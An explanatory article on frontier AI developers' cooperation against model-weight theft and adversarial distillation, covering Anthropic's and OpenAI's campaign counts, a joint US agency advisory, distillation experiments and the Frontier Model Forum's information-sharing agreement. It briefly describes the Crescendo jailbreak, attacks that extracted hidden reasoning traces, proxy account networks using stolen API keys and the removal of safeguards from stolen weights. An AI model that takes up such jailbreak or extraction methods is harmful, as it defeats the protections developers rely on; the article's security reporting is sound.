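# How rival AI developers cooperate against model theft: the Frontier Model Forum and joint security standards

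## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and why would rivals defend it together?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their day. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are examples, and they compete for many of the same customers. They also face the same two threats. Intruders may try to copy the file that holds a finished model, and customers may collect a model's answers in bulk and use them to train a competing one. Since 2023, several frontier developers have funded a non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum, to work on the safety and security of their models, and its members exchange some information about attacks. Competitors don't normally help protect each other's property, and the reasons these ones might do so depend on what an outsider can take.

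### Weights, APIs and distillation

A language model is a very long list of numbers. During training, a program reads enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts those numbers to improve its predictions. The billions of finished numbers are called the model weights, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as the part that represents a model's knowledge. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, the weights sit in what amounts to a single computer file in the developer's lab, and having that file is in practice equivalent to having trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, make a more cautious claim in a passage reproduced in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). They write that the weights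 embody the computing power, prepared data and algorithmic improvements that went into training, and that in "some (though not all) cases" a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. The qualification is reasonable because a thief still needs the hardware and engineers to run a very large model.

Ordinary customers have no access to the file. They use an API, an interface through which outside programs send text to a model and receive only its answers, also as text. The model runs on machines that the developer controls, and the developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts.

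However, a model's answers can also be used as training material. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a company wants its weak model (the student) to get better at arithmetic word problems. It asks a strong model (the teacher) what twelve pens cost if three cost two dollars. The teacher's output includes the working, which is that twelve pens make four groups of three, and four times two dollars is eight dollars. The company stores the question and reply as a pair, then adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes slightly more likely to produce that reply, including the working, when given that question. One pair has almost no effect, but after many thousands of pairs on varied problems, the student starts to solve problems that were in none of them. The company didn't have to pay people to write all those solutions, and it never saw the teacher's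 weights.

Distillation itself is not improper. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that frontier developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. The companies object to adversarial distillation, their term for distilling another developer's model against its terms of use. OpenAI used the term for a campaign that it said it had stopped in July 2026, according to Xakep's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026). The term is the accusers' own, and the line between adversarial distillation and legitimate use is open to argument. When Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in February 2026, Fortune (2026) also discussed where standard industry practice begins.

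### How the two losses differ

Someone who wants a model's weights usually has to break into the developer's systems or get help from an employee. One success is enough, because the thief then has the whole model and can run it on private machines and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND has built a five-level scale that ranks a developer's protection by the class of attacker it could keep from stealing the weights.

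Adversarial distillation doesn't require a break-in. Xakep reports that the people involved in the July campaign prompted OpenAI's models in a way that led them to reproduce internal reasoning that OpenAI normally hides. They had not broken OpenAI's encryption or its databases, or reached other users' conversations. Distillation does require many queries; Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes querying a model millions of times. The result is a partial copy. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios acknowledged in an April 2026 memorandum that the copiers can't replicate the full capabilities of American models and instead make similar ones to sell at a lower price.

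Developers also detect a campaign by its volume, because the individual requests look harmless. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen repeatedly, which told the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights backed by complete and transparent reasoning. Any business customer might write that. Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times, across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Unlike someone who breaks into a server, a distiller looks like a good customer until the developer adds up the activity across accounts.

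Stolen weights become outdated as the developer trains better models, but a distiller with working accounts can keep up. Anthropic says it released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, one of the three companies it accused, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. So a developer has to block every attempt to steal its weights, whereas it can still make a distillation campaign harder and cut it short after it has begun.

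### What it costs, and whom

The developer's loss is commercial. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts the cost of developing a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps to itself) at hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that the weights are the end product of that investment. A competitor who got them for nothing could charge customers far less. A distiller also saves money, though not as much. It is unclear how many sales developers have lost to either kind of copying, and Anthropic gave no estimate in its post.

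When a model is stolen, the public can lose the protection of its safeguards. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can train that behaviour away, as people already do with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such models "can be bypassed" and are "effectively meaningless." Other safeguards depend on the developer monitoring how the model is used. CBS News notes that Anthropic was able to find and ban accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, in part because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees. Anthropic couldn't monitor a stolen copy in this way. For these reasons, the *International AI Safety Report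 2026* rates the risks of stolen weights as similar to those of open weights, but potentially without any of the mitigations.

The case is less settled for distilled copies. Anthropic says they are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, which is plausible because ten thousand worked examples of good programming contain few refusals to learn from. Kratsios went further, claiming that distillation lets copiers deliberately remove protections. But the owner of a distilled model can also train in its own safeguards, and Anthropic published no test of whether the three companies had done so. Anthropic is not neutral either, since in the same post it argued that distillation strengthens the case for limiting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported.

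The harm a theft does to the public also depends on how capable the freely available models are. Moonshot AI, another of the companies that Anthropic accused, publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 and says that the model trails the best closed models overall but matches or beats some of them in certain categories. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need capable models too. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the stolen one, the theft hurts the developer a great deal but adds little danger for everyone else. The theft is more worrying for the public when the stolen model is far better than any freely available one.

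### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented instances of weight theft as of December 2025. But intruders have broken into Microsoft's email systems, and in early 2023 a hacker reached an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's products. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the hacker is not believed to have obtained training data or algorithms.

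The December statement now needs amending. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first bulletin it said that it had no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November it corrected this, saying that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's reconstruction, says the attacker reached "incomplete model weights", as does *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the bulletin.

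A company has confirmed that an intruder got to model weights. How useful those weights would be depends on what "incomplete" means. Part of a file is close to useless, but a complete file from an unfinished training run may work quite well, and 杨's Chinese wording, which means "unfinished", suggests the second reading. It is also unclear whether the intruder took the weights or only had access to them. The weights belonged to customers of a firm that serves open models, so many of them were probably adaptations of weights that anyone can download. The Bloomberg article, which Claims Journal carried, named no frontier developer's model among the losses. The case contradicts a flat statement that no one has ever got at private weights, but it isn't the theft of a frontier model.

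The public record is also best treated as a minimum because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft, and one that does may keep quiet. OpenAI told its staff and board about the forum breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, reasoning that no customer or partner data had been stolen. Outsiders learned of it from the press the following year.

### Why one company's defences matter to the others

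The same actors target several developers. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, issued a joint advisory on distillation. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, they named six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) and listed versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as the targets. This is a government allegation, and most of the targeted developers' own evidence is not public. But it is consistent with Anthropic's account of its own investigation, which says other firms had in some cases seen the same actors behave the same way on their platforms.

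Rival developers have reason to cooperate partly because distillers buy access from middlemen. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it describes commercial proxy services that resell Claude and other frontier models through networks of fraudulent accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Such a network is a problem for every developer whose models it resells, and what one developer learns about it, such as how it registers accounts or pays, may well be useful to the others.

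Ordinary criminals also reuse their methods. The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). In several cases the attackers wanted customers' access keys so they could run models at someone else's expense or resell the access, which is known as LLMjacking. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) quotes Google researchers who say some groups now specialise in breaking in, then hand over to others who do the selling. Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame a single group. Breaches at suppliers can also affect their customers. Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced an incident of their own to Fireworks,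 David writes, although none of the public statements confirms that one intrusion caused all three.

Theft can also shift from one developer to another. A company that wants good examples of programming to train on can try GPT or Gemini if Anthropic shuts it out of Claude. The agencies' list of targets is consistent with that, though it doesn't show that anyone switched because of a ban. Similarly, a government that wants the weights of a frontier model will presumably go for the least protected of several models of similar quality. Protection varies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Once a cheap copy is on the market, it takes customers from every developer, including those whose models nobody copied. Each company therefore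 has a reason to want its rivals well defended, though less reason to pay for their security.

The simplest help one company can give another is a threat indicator, a piece of data that points to an attacker, such as an account detail, a network address or a pattern of requests. In its investigation, for example, Wiz followed keys stolen from two companies and found that each was first misused within 30 minutes, in a single request from a home internet address that was testing several organisations' keys at once. Heavy use of one key began on the fourth day, and the other surfaced after a week in what looked like a resale group. Anyone who had shared that address in the first hour could have given the other organisations days to change their keys.

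In many industries, firms tell each other about attacks through a standing body called an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). These centers also pass on government warnings. WaterISAC, the American water sector's center, sent the agencies' distillation advisory to its members two days after it came out (*Joint Advisory*, 2026).

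## How large are the distillation campaigns, and how much do they help the copier?

Nearly everything the public knows about distillation campaigns comes from the developers who say they were the targets. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published figures, and the American agencies' advisory of September 2026 added a government account. These sources don't all count the same thing, so their totals are hard to compare and shouldn't be added together.

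### What each developer counted

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, describes one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get Gemini to print its full reasoning. Current models write out their working before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary because the full text (the reasoning trace, or chain of thought) is good material for training a competitor. Google says its systems recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the traces. From the range of questions, it guessed that somebody wanted Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

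Google didn't say who that was. It blamed extraction attempts in general on researchers and private companies "all over the world". Commentators have since attributed more to Google than it said. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* includes Google among the developers that accused Chinese companies that February, and Yusuf Mahmood made a similar claim in written testimony to a House committee, citing Google's report.

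OpenAI did accuse a Chinese company, DeepSeek, in a memo it sent the same day to the House Select Committee on China. Bloomberg saw the memo, and its report in the Taipei Times (2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work and its use of "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences. Just Security, a law and policy site, quotes a more specific allegation, that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. These allegations don't indicate the size of the campaign.

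On 23 February, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude (requests and their replies) through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily send.

Anthropic also outlined how it decided who was behind the accounts. It compared network addresses and request metadata (information about a request other than its text). It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of the MiniMax traffic fitted that company's public product plans, and Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Evidence of this sort could identify a culprit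 quite reliably, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic described the records without publishing them.

By September the numbers were far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five. The daily averages in the last column are each total divided by the number of days it covers.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
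|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some exchanges served purposes other than collecting new training data. In one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's replies as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training.

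Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in this way over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from a little over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to the size of a campaign, and a rule that flagged heavy users would have flagged Alibaba's accounts long before Moonshot's.

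Anthropic's count of a single campaign can also change a lot. Lawfare reported that Anthropic had earlier accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September figure of 151 million covers some of the same weeks. Even if all of the earlier traffic fell in May or later and is included in the September figure, at least 122 million exchanges are new. Either Alibaba used Claude much more heavily after 5 June, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed. Developers can count only what they detect, so the true totals may be higher still.

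OpenAI's published count is much smaller than Anthropic's. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI posted on 30 September, describes the July attempt to extract hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users. But OpenAI counted only requests that fitted one extraction pattern, whereas Anthropic seems to have counted everything it attributed to a company, so the gap isn't evidence that people copy GPT less than Claude. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

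OpenAI's attribution is also less well supported than Anthropic's. It linked a "core cluster" of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the operators were a single actor. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many of the users had a link to Moonshot or how often the extraction worked. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the company cited no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. When CyberScoop asked for more detail, OpenAI declined "for security reasons".

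### What the American agencies allege

The NSA, CISA and FBI allege more than any of the developers do. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), alleges that six companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. They also link the copying to specific products, including DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K3, MiniMax's M2 and StepFun's Step 4.

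Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then their dates are wrong. They also list OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, but that model is open-weight, so it isn't restricted.

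The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model at the time, to train Kimi K3. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu, which apparently gave up because of the model's safeguards. The agencies may well have had other sources. The broad allegation that these companies used American models heavily and against the rules is consistent with what Anthropic observed. The advisory is less reliable on which company trained which model on what data.

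The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a campaign of a few thousand requests can help a company more than one of a hundred million.

### How the requests get through

Someone who wants a model's answers in bulk can open ordinary accounts with the developer, under false identities if necessary. The agencies say Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers to save money. Cloud providers sell access to many of the same models, as do aggregators, which are services that offer models from many developers through one connection. The agencies say aggregators automatically obscure user information, which makes it hard for the developer to tell who is using the model.

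The proxy resellers that Anthropic described in February are known in the trade as "transfer stations". Anthropic says they open accounts with fake or stolen credit cards and often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. The agencies report that some companies use software that automatically switches to another route when a developer blocks one.

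A developer can also distill a model without sending it any requests. Some proxy operators record their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, and Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used transcripts it had bought this way. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's, and Anthropic concludes from this that MiniMax set it up to harvest the conversations. Bought transcripts are hard to count because they look like ordinary users' conversations to the developer of the copied model.

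### What a student learns from its teacher

To measure how much copying helps, someone has to train a model on the copied material and compare it with one trained without it. Academic researchers and DeepSeek have published such experiments, which suggest that a small amount of good material can improve a model substantially.

In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. They tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. The model solved 8 problems before the training, 15 after it, and 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer. They suspect that the model had already learned most of the mathematics and that the examples mainly taught it to apply that mathematics.

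DeepSeek (2025), in its paper *DeepSeek-R1*, trained several smaller models on far more material, about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. This was ordinary distillation, since DeepSeek owned the teacher. One student, again a Qwen model, got 72.6% on the same AIME problems. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen base model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, and that version got 47%. For a model of this size, learning from a stronger model worked much better than learning by trial and error. DeepSeek added that developers might still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning to go beyond the best existing models.

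Anthropic's February total of 16 million exchanges is about twenty times the size of DeepSeek's training set. Even the 150,000 exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek are 150 times as many as the s1 researchers needed, which is enough to improve a narrow skill substantially if the answers are good. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought "significant uplift" in programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it published no figures.

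On the other hand, both students were small models far behind their teachers, and mathematics has clear right answers. A company whose model is already close to Claude should expect to gain less. In an older experiment, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models to be about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had picked up its style and barely improved at tasks missing from the training data. These models were smaller still and weren't trained on long reasoning traces, which may be why the later experiments found more benefit.

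OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a test of how much a teacher's exact reasoning traces help a student model. Each training run started from the same pretrained student. One version learned from the exact traces, and the other from what a customer normally sees, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of tools. The teacher's work was on programming and defensive cybersecurity. OKDIARIO reports that the version with the exact traces usually did better after this first stage. After both versions got further training, it was ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing power that OpenAI tested, and the other version did better with less.

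OpenAI takes these results as a sign that hiding the traces can limit how much cyber capability a copier acquires. The results also suggest that a copier who sees only what paying customers see is not much worse off than one who has the traces, and can make up some of the difference with their own training. Because both versions learned from a teacher model, the comparison can't show how much distillation adds in total.

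Developers can hide their models' reasoning to protect it from copiers, but attacks can sometimes recover it. OpenAI says automated attacks recovered reasoning traces from an earlier request 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. If the lower rate holds up outside OpenAI's own tests, copiers will have to rely on visible answers, which a developer can't hide without losing its customers.

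Copiers also use these models for work that the student-teacher experiments don't measure. In February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can have its own model try a problem many times, use Claude to score the attempts, and train the model to produce more like the ones that scored well, without needing Claude's own answers. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude to write training tasks and filter data, and that Alibaba used it to help build internal infrastructure and design new models. In these cases Claude works more like a cheap research assistant than a teacher. The benefit could be large, but it would be very hard to separate from what the company's own engineers achieved.

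### Has copying shortened the American lead?

Chris Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, has claimed that distillation helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured a similar gap and found that it has not narrowed. The best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall between January 2023 and October 2025, and have been about four months behind since January 2026.

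The two don't necessarily contradict each other, because Epoch compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. In 2023 and much of 2024, many of the strongest open models came from Meta, an American company, so Epoch's early figures are a poor measure of how far behind Chinese developers were. Chinese developers could have caught up a good deal while the lag of open models stayed the same.

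Epoch also relies on benchmarks, which are standard tests. A model can do well on them and still be worse at unfamiliar work, and distillation may make this more common if copiers concentrate on the skills the tests measure. Michael Kratsios made a similar point in his April memorandum, writing that the copies appear comparable on select benchmarks, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The lead could be longer than three or four months if measured by what customers can get done with the models, and longer still if it included models that American developers have built but not released to the general public, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

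Distillation's share of any change is even harder to work out. Chinese developers also have good engineers, publish original research and can learn from American papers and open models. Anthropic said in February that their progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but traffic volumes can't establish that. Epoch's steady gap doesn't show that distillation has been useless either, since the open models might have fallen further behind without it. A company that learned from each new American model would trail by roughly the time it takes to collect answers, train on them and release the result. That could explain a lag of a few months, but companies that are good at following others' work could have the same lag without distillation.

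### How far the evidence can be trusted

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' allegations the day after the advisory came out. It said they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The point about distillation doesn't address the American companies' complaint about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service.

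Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called it "too early" at the time to judge whether Moonshot had copied his company's models in this way. Moonshot's denial and Anthropic's traffic counts could both be accurate, because a company might send many requests to Claude and still build a model whose abilities come mostly from its own training.

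The accusers have their own interests. Their products compete with cheaper Chinese models, and OpenAI addressed its February memo to lawmakers. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* calls it ironic that these two companies complain about data theft, since AI developers have trained on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't help establish whether the campaigns took place.

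Outside research partly supports the accusations. In July independent researchers got models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reveal hidden reasoning, and OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses they reported. In separate reports that September, Anthropic and OpenAI each said that people linked to Moonshot had carried hidden reasoning from one conversation into another to have the model write it out. The researchers' work shows that this kind of extraction was possible, but the evidence linking it to Moonshot still comes only from the two companies. American developers exchange information about these campaigns, so the two accounts may not be entirely independent.

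## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and what have its members agreed to share?

Some of that exchange goes through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The FMF was founded before the public dispute over distillation, and its founders were concerned with other risks.

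### Founders, members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023. Their joint statement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, lists four aims: safety research, best practices for developers, collaboration with governments and academics, and AI applications for problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies also wanted the FMF to create "trusted, secure mechanisms" for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. The statement doesn't mention stolen models or distillation.

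Outsiders were sceptical of the FMF. In Fortune's *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members...*, Confino (2023) expected the companies to use it to shape regulation. Futurism called it "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules. The FMF is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such bodies are allowed to lobby, but the FMF says it doesn't. It does publish advice to governments on designing rules for AI developers, and some of that advice would suit its members.

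In October 2023 the FMF appointed its first director, Chris Meserole, who had led AI work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023) also reported a new research fund, with initial commitments of more than $10 million from the members and their partners.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, according to its *Updates*. The Forum said at the time that they had to show they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of making them safer. Meta was then publishing the weights of its best models, so it had little to fear from weight theft. Amazon had more at stake because, like Google and Microsoft, it runs one of the largest cloud businesses, which rent out the machines that other developers' models run on.

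The conditions for joining have changed since 2023. The founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing models. Read literally, no existing model could meet that definition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, a model now qualifies as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Some Chinese developers would probably meet this condition, since the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models.

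According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, besides meeting the capability requirement, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to society and publish guidelines for dealing with those risks. It must also support outside research, commit to funding the FMF for at least three years, and provide evidence that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release.

The FMF still had the same six members in May 2026. No Chinese developer was among them, and neither was xAI (now SpaceXAI), although the American agencies listed its Grok models among the distillers' targets. SpaceXAI and smaller developers were still not members in August. Companies can use what the FMF publishes without joining. For example, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites FMF best practices on red-teaming, which means testing a model by attacking it. But non-members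 don't automatically receive the confidential warnings that members send each other.

The FMF's members fund it through fees and oversee it through a board of their representatives. The founders also promised an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds. In 2024 the FMF still said on its website that a global advisory board would inform its work, but by September 2026 it had removed the reference. It is unclear whether that board ever met. On the same page, the FMF also changed "AI safety" to "AI safety and security" in a phrase about public benefits.

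### The agreement of March 2025

On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about frontier AI risks. It had spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, some trial briefings had already taken place. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompting methods that make a model ignore its safeguards), the FMF helped notify researchers at the other companies.

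The text of the agreement isn't public. The FMF describes it as voluntary, so a member can sign and still keep a particular discovery to itself. It covers three categories of information, some much more relevant to theft than others.

The first is vulnerabilities, flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. The FMF's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the material a model learns from. A company might share a technique like Crescendo, which Microsoft described in 2024. It starts with harmless questions and gradually steers a model towards something it would normally refuse. Microsoft said it could work in fewer than ten exchanges, Business Standard reports. Most jailbreaks of this kind have nothing to do with theft, but some flaws do. The people who got OpenAI's models to reveal hidden reasoning in July 2026 bypassed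 a protection against copying, and any rival that hides its models' reasoning in a similar way would want to know how they did it.

The second category, threats, covers attempts to access models without authorisation or to manipulate them. Members can share the identity of a suspected attacker, a method of attack, or a threat indicator such as the network address from which someone tried stolen passwords. Weight theft falls most clearly under this category.

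It is less clear whether the agreement covers distillation. A distiller who pays for an account uses the model much as other customers do, although using a false name or a stolen API key arguably makes the access unauthorised. A company that buys transcripts from a proxy operator may never access the model at all. Bloomberg's report suggests that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI either read the agreement broadly or have a further understanding with each other.

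The third category, capabilities of concern, covers things models can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously. A developer that finds in testing that its new model can break into a well-defended network without human help could warn the others, whose next models may soon be able to do the same. Such a warning bears on theft only indirectly, by helping the other companies judge what a thief would gain from a model that strong and therefore how well they should protect their own.

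The agreement also limits what members may do with the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety and security. A member may use a rival's warning to improve its monitoring, test its own models, prepare for an attack, or generate artificial training examples to fix a known safety gap, but not to make a better product.

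That rule would be hard to enforce. If Google tells OpenAI that a new Gemini model has become very good at finding software flaws, OpenAI's managers will still know about that progress when they plan their next release. In the brief, the FMF doesn't explain how it would detect misuse, but it says its legal arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell each other.

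The limits also affect distillation, which mainly costs developers money. A member that helps a rival ban a distiller's accounts protects the rival's sales. Anthropic's claim that distilled copies lose their safeguards makes it easier to treat the ban as a safety measure.

### What the members have exchanged

On 16 February 2026, the FMF reported on the agreement's first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had shared the kinds of information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models and systems safer.

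The FMF had also used the shared material to write guidance and build test sets for dual-use prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning an attack. One example is a request to explain how a particular virus infects cells. Developers benefit from comparing which of these requests they refuse, because refusing them all annoys scientists and answering them all may help a terrorist.

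The FMF didn't disclose how many warnings members had sent, how many of the six had sent any, or whether anyone had stopped an attack as a result. It also didn't mention distillation, although Google had reported an extraction campaign four days earlier and Anthropic published its own accusations a week later. In May, the FMF said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it didn't describe any.

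In February the FMF also said it intended to pilot the exchange with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement. As of late June, *FMF Information Sharing* listed no launch of the pilot, and the FMF doesn't appear to have announced one since. It may have begun a pilot without announcing it, but it has published no terms for non-members that want to take part.

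### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May brief, the FMF distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Companies and officials often use "information sharing" more loosely, for anything a developer tells someone else about a security problem.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, often before any harm | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
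| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Parties | Companies, researchers, governments | Companies, regulators, oversight bodies | The company's own teams, affected parties, outside specialists |

Suppose a developer discovers that an intruder has copied part of a file of model weights. Its security team cuts off the intruder's access, changes passwords and calls in forensic specialists, which is incident response. If the law requires it, the company then notifies a government body, which is incident reporting. It can also send the intruder's network address to the other FMF members so they can search their own records for it. This last step is information sharing, and it is the only one of the three that the FMF runs. The FMF said that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting" in its slides of the same title,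 which it presented two days later at a workshop of NIST, the American standards agency.

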